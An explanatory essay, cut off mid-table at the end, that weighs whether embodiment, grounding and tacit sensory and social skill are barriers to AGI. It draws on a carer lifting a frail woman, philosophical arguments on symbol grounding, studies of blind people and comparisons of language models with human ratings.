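# Are Human Senses and Tacit Social Skill a Barrier to Artificial General Intelligence, and What Would It Cost to Replicate Them?

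## What is being claimed about senses, social skill and AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on whether these include physical tasks. Most current candidates are language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Multimodal models also take in images, sound or video. These systems write, program and do mathematics, but on their own they have no hands, skin or sense of balance.

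People see, touch, stay upright, handle objects and get a feel for one another without being able to explain how. Sceptics have long argued that the difficulty of replicating these abilities in machines will prevent AGI or make it too expensive to be practical. They often cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard, the reverse of what people experience.

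The doubt has several versions, and evidence against one may not count against another. An example of an ordinary work task helps distinguish them.

### Getting someone out of bed

A carer helping a frail woman out of bed and onto her feet uses sight, hearing, touch and proprioception, which is the sense of where one's limbs are and how hard one's muscles are working.

| Moment | Senses | Motor skill | Social judgement |
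|---|---|---|---|
| The carer comes in and says good morning | Sight and hearing: the colour of her face, her breathing, a slur in her reply | Hardly any | Is she willing? Is this a morning for chat? |
| The carer rolls her onto her side | Touch: a tense muscle, a damp nightdress | A slow, even push at shoulder and hip | Warn her before touching her, and keep her covered |
| The carer swings her legs down and sits her up | Touch and proprioception: how much of her weight the carer has taken | Two hands doing different jobs at once | Tell a wince of pain from a grumble |
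| They wait on the edge of the bed | Sight: swaying, pallor | A hand close behind her back, not pushing | Give her time without making her feel slow |
| She stands | Touch, proprioception and balance: her knees, the shift of her weight | A lift that tops up her own effort and changes as her effort does | Help enough to prevent a fall, and little enough that she does the standing |

If someone asked the carer afterwards how hard she pulled, she would probably say "as much as she needed". She was relying on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses but cannot fully state, such as how to ride a bicycle or when to stop talking. If the carer had also been telling a story as they stood up, and stopped because the woman had gone quiet, that would be social attunement. Social attunement means noticing what other people feel, want and expect from moment to moment, and adjusting to it without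 deliberate reasoning.

The two are hard to separate in this job because the carer learns much about the woman's mood from signs such as a stiff shoulder or a held breath. They are easier to separate in other jobs. For example, a nurse on a telephone advice line who talks the woman's daughter through the same lift needs to listen well and be attuned to her, but doesn't need to grip anything.

Embodied cognition, a term from philosophy and cognitive science, is the family of views that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts, not only on the brain's information processing. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites one such view, from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, that people build their concepts by physically interacting with the things that words refer to. On this view, the carer's idea of "heavy" would come partly from years of lifting.

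Grounding is the link between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. When the carer says "she's unsteady", the word "unsteady" connects to a sway the carer has felt in her own arms. Bakshi, following the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, asks whether a language model's internal tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens.

### Four different claims

Someone who says that machines lack what the carer has may mean any of four things.

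The boldest claim, the *body claim*, is that a system without a body cannot be intelligent at all. Taken literally, it means that a bodiless program could not be intelligent even about the carer's rota, which involves no lifting. Two recent papers defend embodiment without going that far. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI cannot emerge in a system without embodiment, but they accept that bodiless systems already show human-level ability at particular intellectual tasks. They also define embodiment fairly loosely, as sensing and acting in a physical or virtual environment in a way that mirrors human experience of the world, so a simulated carer in a simulated bedroom might qualify. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, think the peaks of human achievement, such as symphonies and scientific theories,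 need invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness as well as language. They attribute the present limits of chatbots to a lack of embodiment and an apparent lack of awareness.

A system without a body that solved a wide range of problems unlike anything in its training data would count against the body claim. Defenders can reply that such a system only behaves intelligently, but the dispute is then about what "intelligent" means, which test scores can't settle.

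The *data claim* is that a machine cannot learn what people know because the knowledge is not in its data. For example, no manual describes how the woman's weight feels in the half-second before her knees give. Tan and Jaiswal make this kind of argument about text. A caption that reads "a person smiling" already suggests happiness, which is a guess, while a caption that gave the angle of the mouth would be unwieldy and still incomplete. They also argue that any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm.

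The claim about missing data could mean two things. It could mean that nobody has recorded what the carer feels, in which case gloves with pressure sensors would be a start. Or it could mean that no recording could ever be enough, because the knowledge comes only from living through the experience. If a model could not predict the carer's next move from text, but could once it had force readings from a few thousand lifts, that would refute the second version and leave the first as a practical problem that sensors could help solve. If a model made the same predictions from text alone, for situations that no text describes, that would weaken both versions.

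The *task claim* is that machines cannot do the work that needs senses and social skill, however they learn and whether or not they understand anything. A robot would be evidence against this claim if it got frail people up in homes that were not in its training data (researchers call such success transfer), without remote control (teleoperation), and with no more falls, bruises or refusals than human carers have. One smooth lift on video is weak evidence, and so is a run of a hundred lifts without a fall. If good carers have one fall in a thousand lifts, a robot ten times as dangerous would still get through a hundred without a fall more than a third of the time.

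The meaning of the task claim also depends on whether it includes the word "yet." "Machines cannot do this yet" describes the state of robotics in a given year. Without "yet," the claim needs a reason, and people often offer Moravec's, which appeals to the long evolutionary history of perception and movement.

The last claim is the *cost claim*, that a machine could do the carer's work but only at an impractical price. This is hard to debate without a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and practised forecasters, provides a usable limit. In that survey, a system counts as AGI only if its inference cost, the cost of running the model after training, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour. If an hour of the carer's time costs her employer $25, the limit for the same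 work is $125. This covers only computing, so the robot's purchase and repairs would be extra.

A working system that costs less than the ceiling would refute the cost claim for that task. A sound estimate that the necessary computing is cheap would also refute it, though more provisionally. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the machine has to copy the biology of an eye or a fingertip (emulation) or only match its performance (functional replication). Prices also change, so the cost claim can be true one year and false a few years later.

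Even if a carer cannot say how she does her job, and so nobody can write the instructions down, it does not follow without further argument that no machine can do it, since new carers also learn from practice without complete instructions. The claims also differ in what they would rule out. If the body claim is true, it rules out AGI in a data centre but not AGI in a robot, so the lesson may simply be to build robots. The task claim and the cost claim cannot both be true of the same job, because if no machine could ever do the work, there is no price for having a machine do it.

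### Does the carer's work count towards AGI?

The definition of AGI determines whether it could arrive even if robots never learn to get anyone out of bed, but public statements about AGI often omit the definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that, for him personally, "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have proposed tests that require different abilities. Alan Turing's imitation game requires only conversation, while the Wozniak Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

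Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against rival families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological testing, levels of capability or the efficient learning of new skills, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it. Aguilera Briones also cites expert surveys in which wording alone seems to move the date by decades. The median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers is 2047,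 but full automation of labour does not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

Three published definitions show what this means for the carer.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks, within the cost ceiling described above. Lifting a frail woman is physical work, so a system's inability to do it could not delay AGI in this sense. A lack of social attunement could, because the telephone nurse has a mainly non-physical occupation, as presumably do counsellors and negotiators, and a system that fell short in any one of these occupations would not count as AGI. The experts' median date for AGI, conditional on its arriving before 2100, is 2050. That forecast covers work like the telephone nurse's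 but does not include a date for a robot carer.

The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not mention physical work. On a plain reading, care work is economically valuable and therefore counts towards the total. But the charter does not specify whether "most" is measured by wages, hours or kinds of task, so a system with no robot body might meet the definition by one measure but not another. Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, using the term AGI without defining it.

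The most detailed of the three comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to equal or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. The list includes sight and hearing but deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the map has sixteen broad abilities, among them smell, touch, the kinaesthetic sense and skilled movement, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The closest remaining test of dexterity measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer.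 GPT-5 scored 57% on this scale in October 2025, and its lack of hands did not lower that score.

This scheme divides social skill among several categories. Hendrycks and colleagues put cognitive empathy (working out what someone else feels) under common sense, which counts for 2% of the total. Recognising emotion in a face falls under vision, and theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, falls under reasoning. The scheme also includes a test of whether a spoken conversation flows without long delays or too many interruptions. A perfect score would therefore require a system to see that the woman looks frightened and infer that she expects to fall, but not to catch her. The paper has a separate label, "Replacement AI", for machines that do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

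Hendrycks and colleagues justify the omission by saying that their subject is what a mind can do, and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Tan and Jaiswal had rejected this sort of division two years earlier. They argue that if one can exclude motor control as mere robotics, one can exclude vision and language on the same grounds and be left with abstract planning. In their view, even planning needs the body, because whether a route is feasible depends on the body's size and weight and on whether the floor will bear it. The carer's plan for reaching the chair likewise depends on how much weight the woman's legs will take this morning, which the carer learns by feel. Tan and Jaiswal think that most discerning researchers would not call a system AGI until it had run a robot successfully in live, uncontrolled settings for an extended period. That is a prediction about what would persuade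 people, and it could be right even if intelligence needs no body. The scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues rests on the assumption that one can measure the mind apart from its sensors and limbs, which many supporters of embodied cognition would dispute.

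## Does general intelligence require a body?

The usual argument that intelligence needs a body runs as follows.

1. A system understands its symbols only if they are grounded.
2. Grounding needs a body that senses and acts.
3. So a system without a body does not understand.

The third line follows from the first two, but it is about understanding, while many definitions of AGI are about performance. To apply the argument to AGI, a defender must add that nothing can match people across a very wide range of tasks without understanding those tasks. That premise needs as much defence as the first two.

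### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The first premise owes its modern form to Harnad (1990), who asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system that uses it, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as the meaning of a printed sentence depends on its readers. He gives the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Every character she looks up is defined by other characters, so she may learn which ones tend to go together, but she never discovers that one of them means "horse". An English dictionary is circular in the same way if it defines "heavy" as "having great weight" and "weight" as "how heavy a thing is", but someone who has carried a suitcase knows from experience what "heavy" means.

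Only some words need their own link to the world. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, a 2013 study of dictionaries, starts from the idea that a reader who knows some words by other means can learn the rest from definitions. A child who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" without seeing one. The study suggests that people probably learn the words they need for this through direct sensorimotor experience, but does not investigate that. The first premise therefore requires only that a core set of words be grounded.

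*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerned symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate arbitrary symbols by rule, and that he believed it was solvable. He proposed a hybrid system that ties the names of categories to sensory representations and builds its other symbols from those names. Such a system needs sensors and learning, but it does not obviously need a living body. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) says that later writers extended the problem to other kinds of internal representation. The wider version covers language models, whose internal states are long lists of numbers.

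John Searle's older Chinese room thought experiment (1980) also supports the first premise. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rulebook to turn Chinese questions into Chinese answers. Readers outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that neither the man nor the whole room understands Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) objects that the man's lack of understanding does not show that the room lacks it too. A system might understand Chinese even though the part that manipulates the symbols does not, much as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although none of her neurons does. The challenge of explaining how the whole system gets its meanings remains.

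Searle's argument is also hard to use in support of the embodied view. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts that when critics proposed giving the room cameras and microphones, he replied that these would supply "just more Chinese". The man in the room would receive the camera's signals as further marks to look up. If Searle was right, adding a body to a computer does not help it understand, and a robot carer with pressure sensors in its fingers understands no more than a chatbot does.

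Functionalists hold that intelligence is a matter of information processing, whatever the processor is made of. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed an early version in 1976, hypothesising that a suitably organised symbol system has all it needs for general intelligent action. A functionalist can reject the first premise, or can accept it and say that a symbol's relations to other symbols are grounding enough. Chalmers (2024) takes a position close to the second view in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He considers "pure thinkers", beings that think but have no senses, and argues that their thoughts can still be true or false because inference gives them content. A being with no senses could presumably work out that seven is prime, but it is harder to see how it could think about horses. Chalmers accepts that some philosophers who tie meaning tightly to a thinker's surroundings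 would deny that such beings think at all. The first premise is therefore fairly secure if it requires only some anchor for meaning, but much less secure if that anchor must be sensory.

### Why a body might matter

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that AI researchers were wrong to start with internal models of the world instead of perception and action. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) summarizes his view as being that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models merely make it tractable. An engineer following Brooks would first connect a robot's sensors to its motors, so that it turns away when something comes close, and build up from there, whereas a symbolic programmer would give the robot a map of the room and a planner.

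*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, includes statements by individual participants that give evidence that this works for movement. The biologist Hillel Chiel cites robots whose reflexes let them cross rough ground without computing their responses in advance. Cornelia Fermüller, who works on computer vision, says her group has shown that simple motion cues, such as the time left before contact, can be enough for passing through an opening without a full three-dimensional model of the scene. Neither result shows how to extend this approach to tasks such as planning a care home's rota.

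Enactivists make a stronger claim than Brooks, who treats sensing and acting as the foundation on which to build intelligence. They hold that cognition is the activity of a living body sustaining itself in its surroundings. On this view, the carer's shifts of grip and stance are part of her thinking, not the carrying out of decisions she has already made. The computer scientist Alexander Ororbia defends a version of this view in the workshop report. He argues that the computing in an intelligent system is inseparable from the material that does it, and that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to persisting in an environment that could end the system's existence.

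Some of the best evidence for these views comes from patients described by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. They could still reason logically but had lost access to the bodily signals that normally influence decisions, and they decided badly. Bakshi takes this to suggest that such signals are part of how some intelligent behaviour works. The cases do suggest that human decisions depend on these signals, but they don't show that every intelligent system needs them, because a machine might get its priorities from somewhere else.

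Spiegel's definition in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) requires a true AGI to solve problems that arise in physical reality, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Anyone who defines AGI without physical tasks can set that requirement aside, but his other argument, about what a system learns from predicting text, is harder to dismiss.

Spiegel considers the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". It is grammatical, but people reject it because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A model that had never perceived either could reject it too, by putting "fridge" and "apple" into separate grammatical classes and learning that only apples go inside fridges. With a vast amount of text, it could learn enough such rules to seem to understand the world. Spiegel conjectures that language models do something like this.

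According to Spiegel, the main evidence on the other side comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal states. Spiegel replies that a list of moves fully determines an Othello position, but no description fully determines the state of a kitchen. He adds that the network had learned rules that fail in some games, such as "if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list, B4 is empty". The first objection seriously limits what Othello can show about language. The second is weaker, because imperfect rules can still provide a good deal of information about the board, and people use imperfect rules too.

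Neither reply shows that a body is necessary. Spiegel's practical objection is to the plan to build AGI by joining separately trained networks for text, images and action. He argues that training them separately cuts connections that matter. For example, many different movements would carry out the instruction "put the cup down", so training that pulls the words and one movement towards the same internal representation is too crude. He expects the plan to fail in the near term, but he thinks researchers could either think much harder about how to unite the parts or make learning embodied and interactive from the start. He prefers embodied learning but leaves the other option open, so he does not commit to the second premise.

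Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for generally intelligent agents, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that by exploring and changing its surroundings, an agent gets the experience it needs to understand them, and that this understanding gives it meaningful rewards and punishments. The biologist Bing Brunton adds that a brain senses and acts on the outside world only through the body it evolved with. The neuroscientist Joe Paton argues that natural intelligence evolved to control behaviour in complex physical environments, and he doubts that a model that has never grasped anything can know what "grasp" means.

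The workshop report also suggests that a body may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to the "actual" kind. But if the simulated kind does the same work, it will qualify as AGI under a definition based on performance, with or without a body. Christopher Kanan, another participant, would drop the single term "AGI". He separates systems that automate economic work, which he compares to the talking computer in *Star Trek*, from human-like AI, which he thinks needs continual learning and some form of embodiment.

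### Every intelligent animal has a body

Brunton and the workshop report both rely on the fact that every agreed example of intelligence has a body. The report calls humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may be crucial.

Humans and octopuses show that a system with a body can be intelligent, but not that intelligence requires a body. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to study systems without bodies, and biology has none to offer, because unintelligent animals have bodies too. Every intelligent animal also eats and has parents, so inferring that general intelligence requires a body because every intelligent animal has one would make eating and having parents requirements as well. Some enactivists might consistently accept a version of the claim about eating.

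Restricting the list to agreed examples also affects the result, because a bodiless system that performed well would be disputed, partly for lacking a body, and so would be left off.

Embodiment helps explain how intelligence arose on Earth. Natural selection works on organisms, so a brain that used a lot of energy had to help a body survive and reproduce. That is a good reason to expect the embodied route to work and to try it in machines, but it does not show that it is the only route. Ma and Narayanan accept this history but reject the inference that intelligence requires a body. In their view, intelligence was necessary because staying alive in a rich, changing environment is a long and difficult goal, and a complex enough digital environment could pose a goal of similar difficulty.

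### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. From five published definitions of intelligence, they settle on four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They say prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics, but the other three do need it. A system cannot tell good states from bad ones by looking at patterns of symbols, and it learns what causes what by acting and observing the result. But the environment it acts in only has to be consistent and responsive. Programs without bodies reached superhuman play at Go by trial and error, using only the board and the rules.

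Their test case is a language model with software tools, files for memory, and internet access. A cooperative person asks it to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. The agent might try selling code fixes or data processing, then focus on whichever pays best. Each payment or rejection gives it feedback from outside its own text. The person transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but acts only on the agent's instructions.

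A supporter of embodiment will notice that the agent borrows a body whenever it needs one. The example is also a thought experiment whose success depends on the agent being "implemented optimally" with computing that costs almost nothing. The larger gap in the method is that Ma and Narayanan show only that none of their four properties explicitly requires a body. A definition can leave out things that are necessary in practice, as a definition of a marathon leaves out lungs.

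They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, and they concede that embodied experience may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for how a weight will shift. But they do not count physical intuition as part of intelligence in general. Their concession matters more than their thesis for tasks such as helping a frail woman out of bed.

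Mollo and Millière reject the second premise for language models. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat reference, the capacity to pick out particular things in the world, as the central one. They suggest that a model may acquire reference when it is trained on people's ratings of its answers, because its internal states then gain the function of tracking how things are. They think training on text alone might be enough in some limited areas.

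Bakshi treats embodiment as one route to grounding, but neither sufficient nor necessary for it. A robot could have a body and still be badly grounded if the path from its sensors to its concepts were faulty, and a system with no biological body could be grounded through instruments that register physical properties. Bakshi thinks it goes beyond the evidence to claim that a disembodied system cannot achieve general intelligence. He makes the more moderate claim that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot.

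Bakshi applies this to recent robots whose controlling networks learn from internet text and images before they learn from recorded robot movements. He accepts that the movement data is real sensorimotor training but objects to the order, because a child handles cups before learning the word "cup" and the robot learns the word first. This may matter, but Bakshi cites no experiment that compares the two orders. His paper also puts embodiment on a list of 23 constraints that is meant to include only what any general intelligence would need. That claim is in tension with his more cautious assessment and is harder to defend. Studies of blind people and of models trained only on text can test the cautious claim directly.

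### Borrowing other people's grounding

The success of language models can be explained even if they lack grounding. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that these models work around the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. People who write that snow is white have usually seen snow and felt the cold. Their experience of the world leaves patterns in their writing, and a model trained on that text learns the patterns without having the experience.

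Their formal account compares two routes to an answer. A person with a question *h* consults reliable text and can draw from it a set of propositions, P_human(*h*). The model receives a prompt and produces an output, which a human reader interprets as a second set, P_AI(*h*). The model succeeds when

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

that is, when everything it asserts is something an ideally well-informed person could have taken from reliable sources. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it told a customer about a refund policy that the airline did not have. The human side of their diagram also includes direct experience of the world, and the model's side has nothing to match it.

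Floridi and colleagues distinguish perceptual grounding, grounding through reliable channels of information from the world, and social grounding, which means being answerable to other people for what one says. In their view language models have none of these, so their account doesn't support the claim that chatbots understand. But it does undermine the inference that a model without understanding must perform poorly. If they are right, a model can do well wherever people have written enough accurate text, without understanding any of it. They do not draw this conclusion about AGI, and they expect failures to continue where the text is thin or inconsistent.

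Their treatment of testimony seems uneven. They say a person can connect the word "Paris" to the city by reading what others have written, but they say the same reading gives a model no such connection. They could reply that the person already has a core of grounded words, as the dictionary argument requires. The dispute would then be about what could supply such a core. Under their test of success, a true discovery that nobody could have drawn from existing sources would also count as a failure, so the test is of little use for judging original work.

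### Cameras, tools and simulated bodies

Floridi and colleagues say that giving a text-only model a camera, or tools that let it act, would not ground it, because these add content without putting the model in contact with the world. They discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model predicted a word more easily when given a matching scene, by more than the words' tendency to occur together could explain. Disabling some of the internal components that carried information from the scene made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues regard this as only a pattern linking two sets of representations. According to Bakshi, Harnad made a similar point in 2024 when he argued that training on images replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary.

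But human eyes also deliver representations. The retina turns light into electrical signals, and the brain never receives the light. If this kind of conversion disqualifies a robot, it should disqualify the carer too. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception involves experience, which present robots lack. That changes the second premise from requiring a body to requiring conscious experience, and building better robots might never settle whether a machine had it. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether rich enough sensing and acting could one day amount to grounding.

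The table compares what four positions imply for five kinds of system. Some entries apply an author's definition to a case the author does not discuss.

| System | Ma and Narayanan: can it support intelligence? | Fellous and colleagues: is it embodied? | Floridi and colleagues: is it grounded? | Ororbia: does it meet the enactive standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | No, it does not interact | No | No | No |
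| Chatbot with a camera | Not unless it can act | No, it cannot act | No | No |
| Internet agent with tools | Yes | Doubtful: it gets feedback but has no physical form | No | No |
| Agent with a body in a physics simulator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Physical robot | Yes | Yes, if it is autonomous | Not as engineers now build them | Only if its computing is inseparable from its hardware and its survival is at stake |

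Defenders of embodiment disagree about whether a simulated body is enough. Like Tan and Jaiswal, Fellous and colleagues accept simulated systems, provided that these have a body with physical constraints and keep an identity over time. By that standard an AGI could run entirely in a data centre, so the body requirement excludes much less than it seems to. Ororbia holds that the software cannot be separated from the hardware, and that a simulated body would not be enough. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) gives a reason to accept simulated bodies. If the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room simulated a whole person in exact detail, one could suppose that the simulated person understood Chinese, because understanding depends on how a system is embedded in a world, not on how it is implemented.

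Another objection, which Ma and Narayanan trace to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that a digital world could never be rich enough. They answer with the sampling theorem. If a signal contains no frequency above *f*, engineers can reconstruct it exactly from samples taken more than 2*f* times a second. Human hearing reaches about 20,000 cycles a second, so a little over 40,000 samples a second are enough. The theorem shows that a continuous signal can be represented digitally, but a simulator would still lack anything that nobody has measured, such as how a frightened ninety-year-old shifts her weight.

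Even a rich simulator might teach an agent word meanings that don't fit the real world. Bakshi cites 2018 work showing that robot control programs trained in simulators transfer imperfectly to real machines, even when the trainers vary the simulated physics. An agent trained in a simulated bedroom would connect "unsteady" with the way simulated patients sway. How well that meaning fit real patients would depend on how closely the simulation matched them, which the agent could learn only by dealing with real patients.

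## What can people and models learn without a given sense?

If people can get sensory knowledge only through the senses, someone who lacks a sense should learn little about what it reveals from what others say. The philosopher John Locke expected this, and *Aligning sensations* recounts his 1690 story of a studious blind man who announced, after much reading, that he understood what "scarlet" meant. The man said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke meant that words had taught him nothing about the colour. Psychologists have since tested people who were blind from birth, as well as language models, which are trained on far more text than the man in Locke's story had read.

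### Colour and animals without sight

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 congenitally blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants, unlike blind participants, consistently made piles of white, pink, black or grey animals.

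Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer wings and feathers, but not a red breast. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, they should know most about whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. But the sighted participants' labels for their piles agreed most for colour, which the blind participants knew least about, and agreed least for shape.

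Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied, using evidence from text corpora, that sighted people's language is little help in learning the colours of animals. If so, the poor result for colour reflects what people choose to mention and doesn't show that words cannot convey colour.

Inference also misses detail. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows for size, but only the sighted ranked bears above cows. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups disagreed more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar two places are. This difference may not be a shortfall, since sighted people in industrial societies tend to judge animals by looks, while experts rely more on behaviour and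 ecology.

Blind people do much better when a question about colour calls for reasoning. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 39 blind and sighted people how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought two lemons more likely to match than two cars, and both expected stop signs to match because their colour matters to their function. The groups also gave nearly identical answers about invented objects, so neither group could have been reciting remembered facts. Yet the blind participants agreed much less about which colour a familiar object has. Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary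 facts, which is the reverse of what Locke expected.

Blind people can also learn what colours suggest. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2021) found that blind people rate colour words much as sighted people do on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Brain scans by Wang, Bi and colleagues (2020) suggest that sighted people store knowledge of colour in two ways. One region of the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both blind and sighted people, while other regions did so only in sighted people.

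### Losing more than one sense

Deafblind people rely mainly on touch. The best-known attempt to draw a general conclusion from their education took place at a school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, where the psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov and his colleagues taught deafblind children from the 1960s. They began with everyday acts, such as eating with a spoon. A teacher would guide the child's hands, ease off as the child began to take over, and only later introduce gestures and finger-spelling. Four of the school's students entered Moscow State University in 1971 and graduated in psychology.

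The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov presented their success as evidence that practical activity with other people can build a mind almost from nothing. Critics, including the philosopher David Dubrovsky, objected that the four had not started from nothing. One of them, Alexander Suvorov, lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, so he had years of ordinary speech behind him. The critics also argued that some of the others had kept a little sight or hearing. The four show that people who have very little sight or hearing can do university work, but they don't show how far someone who had never had either could get.

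Zagorsk is also poor evidence against the body claim, the view that a system without a body cannot be intelligent. The pupils learned by doing things with their hands, as a supporter of embodied cognition would recommend.

Ian Waterman had the opposite loss. In 1971, when he was 19, an illness destroyed the nerves that carried touch and proprioception from below his neck. He could still see, hear, and feel pain and temperature, and the nerves to his muscles still worked, but at first he could not control his limbs. Jonathan Cole, a doctor who studied him for years, describes in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991) how Waterman taught himself to move again by watching his body and thinking about each movement. He learned to walk, drive and hold down a job, but he was liable to fall if the lights went out while he was standing.

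Waterman's recovery shows that one sense can compensate for much of the loss of another, though slowly and with constant attention. If the carer getting a frail woman out of bed had his condition, she would have to watch her own hands as well as the woman's face. But Waterman had 19 years of ordinary experience before his illness, so his case doesn't show that someone who had never felt movement could learn to move.

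All these people had some working senses, a body and a human brain, which may adapt to the lack of a sense. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for language. So these cases show how well a human can do without a particular sense, but not how well anything can do without all of them.

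### How closely models match people

A language model trained only on text has no senses and no human brain, and it needs far more text than any person could read. Some systems can be compared directly with blind people because researchers have given both the same questions.

In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind adults, 59 sighted adults and OpenAI's GPT-4 how many colours 60 objects were likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). Half were objects whose colours help them do their job, such as a fairy tale book, and half were objects like an instruction manual. Sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with those of each group. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects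 whose colours are useful.

The researchers then looked at the difference within each pair of similarly shaped objects, such as the book minus the manual. On this measure, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). It explained one answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", so its stated reasons are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. But Xu, Peng and colleagues say in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025) that GPT-4 was also trained on images. If they are right, the colour test was not purely a test of what a model can learn from text.

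Xu and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with published ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not directly concern sensing or moving. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular part of the body. "Flower", for example, got one rating for smell and another for the torso.

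People also disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people against how well those people agreed with one another. They counted the scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
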